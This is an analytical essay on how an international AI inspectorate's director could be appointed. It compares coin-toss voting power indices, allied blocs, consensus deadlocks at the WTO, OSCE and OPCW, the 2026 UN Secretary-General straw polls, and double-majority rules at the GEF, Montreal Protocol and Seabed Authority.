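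The coin-tossing assumption makes large bodies appear much less able to act. A two-thirds majority of 35 members requires 24 votes. With random voting, the capacity to act is 2.0%, compared with 15.1% for ten votes out of fifteen, and one member's power to initiate falls from 0.072 to less than 0.009. This happens because the share of yes votes is usually closer to one half when there are more voters, so two-thirds majorities are rarer. A real board of 35 is not necessarily seven or eight times less likely to agree than a board of fifteen, and the IAEA's 35-member board reappointed Amano by acclamation.

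Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, used election results from the United States and Europe to test the assumption that people vote independently and at random. If they did, the winner's margin, as a share of the vote, would shrink with the square root of the number of voters. A state with 100 times as many voters would have margins one-tenth as wide. In the state results of US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, margins shrank much more slowly, with a best-fitting exponent of −0.16 instead of −0.5. The number of voters had a similarly weak effect on margins in elections to American legislatures and in national elections in Europe.

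Gelman and colleagues then removed the national swing from the presidential results and shuffled congressional districts at random between states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what random voting predicts. The assumption of random voting had failed because voters shift together in national and regional swings. The study covered mass electorates, so its numbers don't apply to a board of governments. But governments also move together, through alliances and regional groups, and a board has far fewer members among whom differences could average out.

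In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) also object that the indices either ignore what members want or include it in ways that give unstable results, and that they leave out procedure, above all the power to set the agenda. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (Garrett and Tsebelis, 1999), they criticise modelling uncertainty by treating all outcomes as equally likely.

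The point about the agenda matters for choosing a director because an official who decides which names reach the ballot, or in what order, may have more influence than several voters. Felsenthal and Machover answer that researchers can combine simple votes to model very complicated procedures. Such a model could represent a board vote followed by an assembly vote, but it would still start only after somebody had put a name forward.

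In their more important reply, Felsenthal and Machover agree that the indices leave out members' preferences, but they consider this right when people are writing a constitution. The voting rule will outlast current governments and alliances, so the drafters should work behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, as if they didn't know who would side with whom.

Gelman and colleagues accept that a rule should not depend on passing political patterns, for example by giving Utah extra electoral votes because it is reliably Republican. But they argue that treating all voters equally doesn't require assuming that all combinations of votes are equally likely, and that a general assumption should at least fit the way people usually vote.

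For an AI inspectorate, the veil of ignorance makes sense for a council's elected members but not for states with special rights. Nobody can know which states will hold the ten elected seats in fifteen years, or which states they will be allied with. But a treaty that gives the United States and China special rights already rests on a judgment about which states are powerful and which are rivals, so its drafters can hardly ignore that rivalry when they calculate how much power those rights give.

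One laboratory experiment supports the indices. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, participants with different blocks of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms, mainly by trading support. Two standard indices reflected participants' actual power, while other indices and the simple share of votes did not. However, the experimenters designed the chat rooms and chose the participants to keep out other political forces. The critics worry about those forces, and a superpower could use many of them to influence a small state's vote.

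### Adding allies

The simplest way to include alliances in the calculation is to treat states that always vote together as one member with several votes. Suppose an AI power has three loyal allies on the council of fifteen, a candidate needs ten votes, and the other eleven members still vote by coin toss. The bloc of four has a power to prevent of 0.977, compared with 0.405 for one state alone, and a power to initiate of 0.331, compared with 0.072. It can therefore block a candidate almost as if it had a veto, even though the rule doesn't give any single state one. With five loyal allies, the bloc does have a veto, and its power to initiate reaches 0.595.

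Another way to measure power, without coin tosses, is to count how many allies a state needs. If a rule requires two-thirds of all members, twelve states on a board of 35 can block a candidate and 24 can impose one. On the council of fifteen, it takes six states to block and ten to impose. The next table shows how many other states an AI power must win over when its rival takes the opposite side.

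| Rule | Allies needed to block | Allies needed to impose |
|---|---|---|
| Ten votes of fifteen | 5 | 9 |
| Ten of fifteen, including both AI powers | None | Impossible |
| Ten of fifteen, including at least one AI power | 5 | 9 |
| Nine of fifteen and no veto by five permanent members | None | Impossible |
| Unanimity | None | Impossible |
| Weighted votes, 51 needed: United States | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted votes, 51 needed: China | 10 | 10 |
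| Weighted votes, 67 needed: United States | None | 9 |
| Weighted votes, 67 needed: China | 5 | Impossible |
| 24 votes of 35 | 11 | 23 |

These counts don't depend on how likely any coalition is, so they avoid the main objection to the indices. But they don't measure how hard each ally would be to win. Five governments that depend on an AI power for chips or military protection may be easier to persuade than one that doesn't.

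The first and third rules look identical here because the two AI powers are on opposite sides. If both oppose a candidate, they can block the appointment without allies under the rule that requires at least one of them to support it. Under the plain ten-vote rule, they would need four more states. Joint opposition is quite possible, since both would be under inspection and might dislike a strict candidate.

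If an AI power has a fixed number of reliable friends, both blocking and capture are harder on a board of 35 than on a board of fifteen. With five such friends, it can block a candidate on a board of fifteen but falls six votes short on a board of 35. If its friends make up about a third of the board whatever its size, enlarging the board gives little protection.

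## What happens when every member must agree?

International organisations regularly appoint their heads without any objections. The coin-toss calculation makes unanimity look almost impossible, but it does not allow for members staying silent.

The chair usually asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody speaks, declares the decision adopted. A government that mildly dislikes a candidate has little reason to speak, because an objection sets it publicly against everyone else. It can also put its disagreement on record and still let the decision pass. In October 2025, China and Iran "dissociated themselves from the consensus" on a plan to speed up the destruction of any chemical weapons left in Syria, and the Council adopted it, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 110th Session of the Executive Council* (2025). A formal objection would have forced the Council to vote or drop the plan.

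Consensus therefore gives little trouble until a member cares enough about a candidate to object openly.

### The United States and the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers trade rules and settles disputes about them. In 2020 the United States refused a candidate for Director-General whom nearly all the other members were ready to accept. The WTO is only loosely comparable to a verification body, because its Director-General has no inspectors and makes no findings against members.

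The WTO's rules for appointing its Director-General date from December 2002, three years after a deadlock that ended with two candidates splitting the job. Under the *Procedures for the Appointment of Directors-General* (2003), the process starts nine months before a term ends. Nominations take one month, candidates then have three months to make themselves known, and members have two months to choose, so the choice should be made three months before the term ends. In the last stage, the chair of the General Council, where all members sit, consults every delegation with the help of two other chairs. After each round, the candidates least likely to attract consensus withdraw, until the chair can recommend one name. If there is still no consensus by the deadline, members "should consider" a vote as a last resort, "by a procedure to be determined at that time".

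Roberto Azevêdo upset this timetable in May 2020 by announcing that he would leave on 31 August, a year early. Nominations ran from 8 June to 8 July, according to the WTO's *General Council agrees guidelines for final stage of DG selection* (2020), and produced eight candidates. Each delegation confidentially told the chair, David Walker of New Zealand, whom it preferred, and Walker announced which candidates remained. The field shrank to five in September and to two in October: Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, a former finance minister of Nigeria, and Yoo Myung-hee, South Korea's trade minister.

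On 28 October, Walker told members that Okonjo-Iweala "clearly carried the largest support" and had backing from every region, according to the WTO's *Members Indicate Strong Preference for Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala as DG but US Objects* (2020). The United States said it would oppose her and continue to support Yoo. Its official reason was Okonjo-Iweala's lack of experience in international trade, according to Agence Europe's *United States is blocking appointment of next Director-General of WTO*. Every other delegation that spoke that day apparently agreed to join a consensus, according to *The WTO DG Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Kanth's *US blocks selection of Nigeria's candidate to be next WTO DG* (2020) reports that the American ambassador, Dennis Shea, reminded the meeting that members decide who gets the job. Shea was right about the rules, because the chair can only recommend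 a candidate after counting members' preferences.

Walker had called a meeting for 9 November to make the decision, but postponed it. *The WTO Selection Process for the Next Director-General* (Stewart, 2020) was still setting out possible next steps on 19 November.

Members could have voted. The WTO's founding agreement gives each member one vote when consensus fails, and a majority of the votes cast decides. With 164 members, 83 votes would have been enough even if everyone had voted, and Okonjo-Iweala very probably had them. Members may have avoided a vote because the 2002 procedures left the voting method open, so they would first have had to agree on how to vote, and because the United States could have disputed every step.

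Many governments also disliked voting in principle. In earlier talks on the selection process, members showed "extreme reluctance" to vote and accepted it only as a last resort, according to Third World Network's *Doha-style democracy for WTO at Cancun?*. Even members who accepted voting in principle disagreed about what a fair vote would look like. The European Union and Japan said they would prefer votes weighted by trade, which Brazil and India rejected.

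Waiting also had few drawbacks. The United States held a presidential election on 3 November, and RNZ (2020), New Zealand's public broadcaster, noted beforehand that Donald Trump might be leading a lame-duck administration by the time of the meeting. A vote would have saved only a few months, but it would have humiliated the WTO's most powerful member and might have given an American government already hostile to the organisation a reason to leave.

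In the meantime, the WTO had no head. Under its procedures, the General Council is supposed to make one of the deputies Acting Director-General. But the Council also decides that by consensus, so the rule is of little use if the member blocking a new head blocks the stand-in too. The United States pressed for the American deputy, members could not agree, and the four deputies, from Nigeria, Germany, the United States and China, led the organisation on what IHS Markit (2020) called "a joint acting basis".

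On 5 February 2021, the new Biden administration announced its support for Okonjo-Iweala, and Yoo withdrew. The General Council appointed Okonjo-Iweala by consensus on 15 February, and she took office on 1 March, six months after Azevêdo left. A US election, rather than any WTO rule, had ended the deadlock.

Members avoided a repeat in 2024 by acting early. Okonjo-Iweala's first term ran until 31 August 2025, so under the 2002 timetable the appointment process would have opened around the end of November 2024. African governments asked for an earlier start, officially to help prepare the next ministerial conference. Nobody else stood, and members reappointed her by consensus on 29 November, seven weeks before Trump returned to office. An inspectorate could do the same, but only if it has an incumbent worth keeping and the AI power's current government agrees.

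### An appeal court without judges

The 2020 vacancy did limited damage because deputies could do most of the Director-General's work. Vacancies did more damage at the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. It is meant to have seven members, and three must sit on each case. Since 2017, the United States has blocked appointments to the body until WTO members address its complaints about how the body works. *Tensions between consensus and voting in WTO decision-making*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes how, in December 2019, too few members were left to hear new appeals.

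Because the appeals court has no judges, a government that loses a case can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The European Union, China and some other members have set up a substitute appeals process among themselves, but it does not bind the United States.

Steptoe argues that WTO members have a clear legal basis for appointing Appellate Body members by majority vote, yet none has openly invoked it. *Breaking the impasse of appointing members of the WTO Appellate Body* makes a similar case for a vote in the General Council. It also addresses the worries holding governments back, that a vote would damage the habit of consensus and that filling the seats would remove the leverage for reforming the system. In early 2024, ministers reaffirmed a commitment to restore dispute settlement within the year, but they had no agreement by the end of it, and the seats remained empty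 in 2025.

An empty director's post could disable an AI inspectorate in the same way if only the director could send findings to the governing board.

### Monitored states and their monitors

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, from North America to Central Asia. It appoints its top officials by consensus, with no provision for a vote if consensus fails. In one respect it resembles an AI inspectorate more than the WTO does, because its Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights and its Representative on Freedom of the Media monitor how all 57 governments keep their commitments. Any one of those governments can block the reappointment of the people in charge.

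The terms of four OSCE officials ended in July 2020: the Secretary General, the High Commissioner on National Minorities, the media representative Harlem Désir, and Ingibjörg Sólrún Gísladóttir, who headed the human rights office. A second three-year term is usually a formality, according to the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2020), but Azerbaijan and Tajikistan refused to extend Désir's term, and Turkey and Tajikistan blocked Gísladóttir's. Azerbaijan had sent a note of protest about Désir, according to Caucasus Watch's *Azerbaijan blocks appointments of high ranking OSCE officials*. Asia-Plus' *How Tajikistan blocked term extensions for key OSCE officials* (2020) reports that Désir and Gísladóttir had also both annoyed the Tajik government.

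OSCE members had filled the four posts as a package in 2017 (commonspace.eu, *The OSCE in crisis*), and the deal failed as soon as states objected to parts of it. On 13 July 2020, the 57 states could not even agree to keep the four officials until a ministerial meeting in December (Daily Sabah, 2020). All four posts were empty from 18 July.

Albania, which then chaired the OSCE, backed a senior official in each of the three monitoring offices. In an OSCE statement, the human rights office's first deputy director is entrusted with "uninterrupted implementation" of the mandate, but only "routine functions" are mentioned for the media and minorities offices. A caretaker responsible for routine functions will probably not start a dispute with a government, which would have suited Azerbaijan.

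On 4 December, after four and a half months, ministers agreed by consensus on new officials for all four posts. Helga Schmid of Germany became Secretary General, and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *PA President and SG welcome appointments of top four posts* names the other three. Azerbaijan, Tajikistan and Turkey had got rid of two officials who displeased them, though they had not installed officials of their own choosing. The other members had accepted this so that the posts could be filled.

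If renewing an official's term requires consensus, any state under scrutiny can in effect dismiss the official when the term ends, without giving a reason or finding an ally. For an AI inspectorate, this would be worse than a difficult first appointment, because at renewal the states would already know how strict the director is.

The OSCE deadlocked again four years later. In December 2023, members could agree only to extend the four officials' terms until September 2024. The posts then stood empty for about three months, until ministers accepted another package in December 2024. A Turkish diplomat became Secretary General, a Greek one took the human rights office, and a Norwegian and a Dutch official took the other two posts. Packages make consensus easier to reach because several governments get something. An inspectorate has only one director, so its members would have to offer each other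 deputies' posts or other favours instead.

### Straw polls at the OPCW

The OPCW also prefers consensus, and its last three selections of a new Director-General, in 2009, 2017 and 2025, each filled the post without a gap. Unlike the OSCE, it can decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, first in the Council and then in the assembly.

Leaked American cables describe the 2009 selection in unusual detail. Seven governments had put forward candidates. According to the cable republished as Scoop's *Wrap-Up for OPCW Executive Council Session* (2009), the Council's chair, Jorge Lomónaco of Mexico, consulted all delegations in August and early September and began straw polls on 5 October. Members ranked the candidates, and higher ranks earned more points. Ahmet Üzümcü of Turkey led from the first poll, but nobody withdrew. Lomónaco then reduced the number of preferences and released the full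 figures, so that weak candidates could no longer believe they were doing well. Finland and Switzerland withdrew their candidates together on 13 October, and Indonesia followed the next day.

That left four candidates, and each member could list three of them. The numbers below come from the two cables, the second of which WikiLeaks published as *Cable 09STATE107329*. The first column follows from the cables' statement that all six of the British candidate's first preferences passed to Üzümcü.

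| Candidate | First preferences, 14 October | Members who did not list the candidate, 14 October | First preferences, 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmet Üzümcü (Turkey) | 15 | 0 | 21 |
| Benchaa Dani (Algeria) | 11 | 17 | 11 |
| Peter Gottwald (Germany) | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| John Freeman (United Kingdom) | 6 | 12 | Withdrawn |

Delegations paid most attention to the middle column. Fourteen of the Council's 41 members are enough to block a recommendation, and 17 had left Dani off their lists. The American diplomats observed that Gottwald and Freeman, with 12 omissions each, were also close to being blocked in "a potential two-thirds ballot", though nobody had called one. The figures overstate the hostility, since a member who listed three of four candidates had to leave one out, but no member left out Üzümcü.

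Britain suggested that Gottwald and Freeman withdraw together. Gottwald refused, and Freeman withdrew alone on 15 October. Even then, Üzümcü had only 21 first preferences, seven fewer than a formal vote would have required. Governments spent that evening asking Algeria and Germany to withdraw their candidates. Both did so the next morning, and the Council recommended Üzümcü by acclamation. *OPCW Chooses New Director-General*, by Meier and Horner, cites observers who described relief at having avoided a formal vote.

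In 2017, there were again seven candidates. The announced plan was to begin straw polls on 13 September and hold a vote if several candidates remained when the Council met in October, according to Sanders-Zakre's *Seven Vie for OPCW Director-General* (2017). Fernando Arias of Spain won three successive polls by growing margins, according to *OPCW elects new Director-General*, a note by the chemical industry association ICCA. The others dropped out, including Lithuania's candidate on 5 October and Hungary's on 6 October, and the Council selected Arias on 12 October. The assembly confirmed the choice on 30 November.

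The 2025 contest was harder. Eleven governments nominated candidates by the deadline of 16 May. Each regional group interviewed them in June, and on 7 July each candidate gave a presentation and answered one question from each of the five groups, following the programme in the OPCW's *Report on the Current Status of the Process of the Appointment* (2025). Straw polls began on 15 September. Six candidates had withdrawn by 19 September, but only on 9 October, the day of the tenth poll, was a single candidate left. The OPCW gives the dates of all the polls and withdrawals but no vote counts. Germany, which chaired the Council, called the process "challenging" in *110th Executive Council under German chairmanship* (2025), published by its Permanent Representation to the OPCW.

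The Council recommended Sabrina Dallafior Matter of Switzerland by consensus, according to *Agenda Item 12*, by India's delegation to the OPCW. The United States and China both sat on the Council, and neither blocked the choice. The assembly appointed Dallafior as Director-General in November 2025, and she took office the following July, Okaz reported.

### Does the threat of a vote make the difference?

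Long before the dispute over Okonjo-Iweala, *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) proposed reviving the vote at the WTO as a possible last resort, so that members would block consensus only to defend important interests. On this view, consensus works when members believe that an objection would lead to a vote. The OSCE, WTO and OPCW cases fit this view. The OSCE had no vote available, the WTO had one that nobody expected to be used, and delegations at the OPCW planned for one.

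The best test is the reappointment of Arias in 2021, because that time a great power was unhappy. Interfax's *No competition in OPCW director general election campaign* reports that Russia's ambassador complained that the OPCW had not opened a competition for the post. Quinn (2022), in *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*, reports that Russia dissociated itself from the assembly's decision but did not call for a vote, so the reappointment passed by consensus.

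Russia had good reason to expect defeat. In April 2021, after talks on a consensus text failed, the assembly had suspended the voting rights of Russia's ally Syria by 87 votes to 15, according to Arms Control Today's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. At the session that reappointed Arias, members voted 85 to 10 against the use of certain incapacitating chemicals in law enforcement, with Russia and China among the ten. If 85 members support a proposal that needs two-thirds of those voting, 43 must vote against it to defeat it, more than four times as many as sided with Russia on that question.

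A rough calculation shows why a state's decision to object depends more on whether it expects a vote than on whether the rules allow one. Suppose a state gains three units by keeping a candidate out and loses one unit of goodwill if it objects and is outvoted. If it believes the others will call and win a vote with probability *p*, its expected gain from objecting is 3(1 − *p*) − *p* = 3 − 4*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below three-quarters. Russia could reasonably have put *p* close to 1 in 2021. The United States could have put it close to zero at the WTO in 2020, even though the rules allowed a vote. When a state has more at stake, *p* must be higher to deter it from objecting.

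The OPCW record is weaker evidence for an AI inspectorate than it looks. In 2009 the American delegation could support more than one candidate, and in 2025 Russia had no seat on the Council because it had repeatedly failed to win election. According to *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Krychkovska, 2025), Russia lost again that November, for the third year in a row. So in the selections where the vote figures or the candidates are known, no great power on the Council fought hard against the winner. The claim about votes may therefore describe only contests in which the strongest members had little at stake.

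The OPCW could outvote Russia without losing its purpose, but an AI inspectorate would lose its purpose if it drove out the United States or China. In the OPCW's most famous vote on its leadership, members dismissed José Bustani in 2002, as the United States wanted. OPCW members have never voted a director into office over the objection of a state they cannot do without, and WTO members declined to try.

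Drafters can still raise *p*. The WTO's members had to decide whether, when and how to vote, and each decision gave the objector another chance to delay. If a treaty fixed the method and date in advance, the other governments would not have to start a confrontation, because the vote would take place unless they stopped it. An AI power might still threaten to leave, but it could no longer win merely because nobody wanted to be the first to call for a vote.

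### A director whom everyone accepted

One serious argument for consensus is that an inspectorate depends on cooperation it can't compel, including visas for its staff and access to data centres and technical records. A government that agreed to a director will find it harder to dismiss that director's findings as the work of a rival's appointee, and it has less excuse for turning inspectors away. If members outvote an AI power to fill the post, that government might deny the director access to the sites the body needs to inspect.

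Lomónaco made a similar argument in 2009, telling Meier and Horner that the selection had shown an ability to work as a team that was rare in international organisations. Some had feared a contest between Western and non-aligned states, like the one over the IAEA's Director-General that year, but Üzümcü took office without such a split.

There is little evidence that this goodwill produces access when a state has something to hide. Russia sat on the OPCW Council that recommended Arias in 2017. Yet Quinn reports that at the end of 2021, 55 states were still calling on Russia to cooperate with an investigation into the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and to negotiate a technical visit by the OPCW. One case can't show that a director elected over Russian objections would have done as well, but it does suggest that access depends much more on what is being investigated than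 on how the director was chosen. If so, an AI power's consent to the director's appointment helps most in routine inspections, where that state would probably cooperate anyway.

Some of the benefit is available without a veto. The 2009 polls showed that all 41 members could accept Üzümcü, whereas a ballot with one choice per member would have shown only 21 votes for him. A governing board could likewise ask its members which candidates they find acceptable, then put the most widely accepted one to a two-thirds vote. The other members would see before the vote if an AI power had rejected every candidate, but that power could not stop them from holding the vote.

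## What happens when two groups of states must both agree?

A two-thirds vote stops a single AI power from keeping the director's post empty, but an AI power may refuse to join a body where others can outvote it. A double majority is a compromise in which a candidate must win a majority of the AI powers and a separate majority of the other members.

The UN uses an extreme form of this rule to choose its Secretary-General. A candidate needs nine of the 15 votes in the Security Council, and none of the five permanent members may vote against the candidate. The Council then recommends the candidate to the General Assembly of all 193 states, where a simple majority of those present and voting is enough unless the Assembly decides to require two-thirds, according to *Power, Process and Participation* (2026) by Security Council Report, a think tank that monitors the Council.

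The Assembly receives only one name and has never rejected it, so its consent has become a formality. During talks on new rules in 2025, negotiators considered a secret straw poll of the whole Assembly, whose results would go only to the Council's president. The permanent members would not accept this, and the final text does not mention a poll. The choice is therefore made in the Council, where a candidate must be acceptable to a majority of the members and to all five permanent members.

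### Ten straw polls in 2026

The selection of António Guterres's successor formally began on 25 November 2025, when the presidents of the Council and the Assembly invited nominations. The Council's ten elected members had wanted the invitation to set a 1 April deadline for candidates. According to Security Council Report, the permanent members refused because they wanted flexibility. The Council said only that it "plans" to make a recommendation "in a timely manner".

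In the Security Council's first straw poll for the next UN secretary-general, on 30 July, Rebeca Grynspan came first of seven candidates (Massoud, 2026, *UN Security Council holds first secret straw poll*). Grynspan is a former vice-president of Costa Rica who heads the UN's trade and development body. In the second poll, on 21 August, Guyana's UN ambassador, Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, received the most votes of eight candidates (Massoud, 2026, *Security Council holds second secret straw poll for next UN chief*).

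In these polls, each member marks "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion" for every candidate. The Council doesn't publish the results, but they leak within hours. At first all members used identical ballots, so nobody could tell whether a "discourage" vote was a threatened veto. At the sixth poll, on 16 October, the permanent members used red ballots. Grynspan led with nine "encourage" votes, which would have been enough without the veto. But she, Rodrigues-Birkett and IAEA head Rafael Grossi of Argentina each received two red "discourage" votes (ABC News, *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support*, 2026). American officials had indicated for weeks that they considered none of the candidates ideal.

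Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, then joined the race. The seventh poll, on 30 October, used identical ballots again (Goldberg, *A Clear Frontrunner, But No Clear Winner*, 2026). Grynspan rose to 11 votes, while six members discouraged Nusseibeh (Arete News, *Grynspan widens lead in U.N. race as UAE candidate trails*, 2026). On 5 November Grynspan reached 12 votes (Al-Monitor, *Costa Rica's Grynspan extends lead in UNSG poll as Nusseibeh places fourth*, 2026). The ninth poll, on 20 November, also produced no winner, and the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, called on candidates without enough support to step aside (Massoud, *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*, 2026).

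The tenth poll took place on 30 November, again with red ballots. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives these figures for the four leading candidates:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | "Discourage" votes from permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
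| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The other four candidates were María Fernanda Espinosa and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador, Olara Otunnu of Uganda and Feridun Sinirlioğlu of Turkey.

Nusseibeh had three fewer supporters than Grynspan but may have been closer to winning. She needed one more vote and a change of mind by one permanent member, whereas Grynspan had to win over two permanent members. The ballots are secret, but the Lowy Institute's *Asking “who will be the next UN Secretary-General” is the wrong question* identifies the two as probably the United States and Russia.

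### What if nobody is chosen by 31 December?

The Security Council has left its decision until December before, recommending Kurt Waldheim on 21 December 1971, days before the new term began. No Secretary-General has ever finished a term without a successor, but the UN Charter has no rule for a vacancy, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026).

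Much of the UN would carry on without a Secretary-General. Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, compared this situation to a supertanker whose captain has died. The first officer can do a lot, but cannot make senior appointments or handle the budget. The Global Observatory's *Avoiding Deadlock in the Selection of a New UN Secretary-General* (2026) points out that only the Secretary-General can use Article 99 of the Charter to formally bring a threat to peace before the Security Council.

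Each way of covering the gap has a problem. Guterres could stay on temporarily, but IANS's *UN may need contingency plan* (2026) reports that he has said he won't, and the Lowy Institute says Washington has reportedly ruled it out. The Council and Assembly could appoint an acting head, but that would normally require a Council recommendation, which any permanent member could veto. Waltz has talked of "some type of caretaker", but the Lowy Institute writes that the United States has signalled it would resist an acting appointee.

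If the post of Secretary-General were unfilled, the Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed, could take charge, but the 1998 resolution that created her post assumes that there is a Secretary-General for her to act for. The Global Observatory warns that if she took decisions reserved for the Secretary-General, they would have no legal basis. It suggests that the General Assembly could instead act alone under its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which lets it make recommendations when vetoes stop the Security Council from responding to a threat to peace. The permanent members would probably dispute that an unfilled post threatens peace.

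The front-runner may also lose supporters gathered over ten polls if voting continues past 1 January, when five new elected members replace outgoing ones on the Council.

On 5 December, Guterres called the Security Council "paralysed" and said that the next Secretary-General must be independent of powerful states, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026). Two days later there was still no successor. *With No Successor, Guterres Set to Leave UN Top Job in December* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted an unnamed member of one candidate's team as saying that Guterres would "definitely leave" anyway.

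### The same ballots without a veto

The council in the treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same make-up as the Security Council, but it appoints a director by a two-thirds majority, without vetoes. Under that rule, Grynspan's 11 votes on 30 October would have elected her two months before the post fell vacant. She would also have won on 5 and 30 November, with at least ten votes each time. No other candidate would have won on 30 November, even if only the votes cast had counted, because the best result among the others, eight votes out of 13, was less than two-thirds.

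The tenth poll can also be used to test rules that give the AI powers a special role. Grynspan's 11 "encourage" and four "discourage" votes add up to 15, so every member took a side. If her two permanent opponents were the United States and Russia, China must have encouraged her. In that case, the United States could have blocked her under a rule requiring ten votes including those of both AI powers, but she would have won if the ten had to include only one of them.

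Members might have voted differently, however, if the poll had been binding. A government could have encouraged Grynspan as a courtesy to Costa Rica if it expected another state to veto her. Without a veto, her opponents would have had a strong reason to look for allies. They had four votes and needed six, so two of her 11 supporters would have had to change sides, and the United States can put a lot of pressure on two elected members. Without a veto, the race might also have included people whom a permanent member would otherwise have been certain to block.

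Grynspan won at least 11 votes in three of the last four polls, so the Council had a candidate with broad support. Under a two-thirds rule, the objectors would have had to persuade other governments instead of just waiting.

### How the UN got out of earlier deadlocks

In October 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie of Norway, the first UN Secretary-General, and the United States threatened to veto anyone else. On 1 November the General Assembly extended Lie's term by three years without the Security Council's recommendation, with 46 votes in favour, five against and eight abstentions. Lie's supporters argued that the Assembly was not making a new appointment, only amending its own 1946 resolution on the length of the term. The Soviet Union called the extension illegal.

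That manoeuvre would be hard to repeat. The Council's 1946 recommendation of Lie did not mention the term of office, but since 1976 the Council has usually specified when a term begins and ends.

Lie announced his resignation in November 1952, under pressure from both Moscow and Washington, and stayed until Dag Hammarskjöld of Sweden took over the following April. Before leaving, he let the FBI into the UN's headquarters to investigate and fingerprint American staff. The Global Observatory treats this as a danger of a "lame duck" period. The episode also shows what an AI power might ask of a weakened director whose term it had helped extend, such as access to the inspectorate's staff files.

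UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash on 18 September 1961. For nearly seven weeks an American aide, Andrew Cordier, ran the UN informally, over Soviet objections. Cordier could not change the size or strategy of the UN force in the Congo, or its rules on using weapons, without decisions by the member states. Moscow used the vacancy to push for replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one from the Western countries, one from the communist countries and one from the non-aligned countries. If the three had needed to agree, the deadlock would have moved from the Security Council into the Secretary-General's office. An AI inspectorate with an American and a Chinese co-director would run the same risk.

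On 3 November 1961 the Assembly appointed U Thant of Burma as acting Secretary-General for the rest of Hammarskjöld's term. According to IANS, France had objected to Thant because he sympathized with Algerian independence, and accepted the temporary title as a compromise. Thant became full Secretary-General a year later. A temporary appointment can get a candidate past a veto, but the candidate will know during the trial period which government is still undecided.

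The 1981 deadlock over the UN Secretary-General is the closest precedent for an inspectorate with two AI powers, because China and the United States were on opposite sides. China vetoed a third term for Waldheim, an Austrian, because it wanted a Secretary-General from a developing country. The United States vetoed Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. The Security Council held 16 ballots between 27 October and 17 November without a result. Its president, Olara Otunnu, who is one of the candidates in 2026, then persuaded both men to step aside. In a forerunner of the Council's straw polls, he asked the five permanent members to mark which of nine other people they would discourage, and all 15 members to mark which they would encourage. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru proved widely acceptable, and the Council recommended him on 11 December.

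In November 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt, although the other 14 Security Council members supported him. Under a two-thirds rule he would have kept the post. Boutros-Ghali withdrew, four other Africans entered the race, and Kofi Annan of Ghana soon led. One permanent member, widely believed to be France, kept voting to discourage Annan's candidacy until the eighth poll, on 13 December. Security Council Report says the general understanding is that France relented after being promised a senior UN post. A state with a veto can therefore gain influence over an organisation without choosing its head. In an inspectorate, a state might drop its objection in return for the deputy's post that supervises the inspectors.

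### Two majorities and no single veto

Each of the five permanent members has a veto because all five must accept the candidate. Counting their votes separately would not by itself create a veto, and several organisations have double majorities that no single state can block.

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects, mostly in developing countries. Its Council tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a formal decision needs the support of states that make up at least 60% of all participants and have provided at least 60% of total contributions. With 186 participants, that means at least 112 states. Developing countries are numerous enough to block a decision. Donors can also block one if together they have provided more than 40% of total contributions, but no single donor comes close to that share. The rule covers the appointment of the GEF's chief executive,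 but none is known to have been appointed by a formal vote of this kind.

An inspectorate could weight votes by computing power instead of money. With the GEF's percentages, this would give the United States a veto, since it almost certainly has more than 40% of the world's AI computing power. China has a much smaller share, so it would not get one. A cap on the share any state can count, say at 30%, would remove the American veto.

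The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires two groups of states to agree before its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already under control. These decisions bind all parties. In the original text, two-thirds of those present and voting had to agree, and they had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. An amendment agreed in 1990 replaced the consumption test. A decision now needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. In practice, the parties have reached these decisions by consensus.

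The parties don't elect the head of the Protocol's secretariat, which the UN Environment Programme provides. The Protocol's fund for developing countries is a closer parallel, because an executive committee of seven developing and seven developed countries nominates its chief officer. If consensus fails, this committee too can decide by double majority. With all 14 members voting, two-thirds means ten votes, which must include at least three from each group. Requiring a separate majority in each group therefore changes the result only if the ten votes split seven to three. When the groups are the same size, a two-thirds rule already requires most of the support from each group that a double majority would.

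The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the deep ocean floor. Its Council of 36 states votes in four chambers. Three have four members each, drawn from the major consumers or importers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining, and the major exporters. The fourth consists of the developing states among the other 24 members. If consensus fails, most decisions of substance need two-thirds of those present and voting. A majority in any chamber can also block them, which takes three states in a chamber of four.

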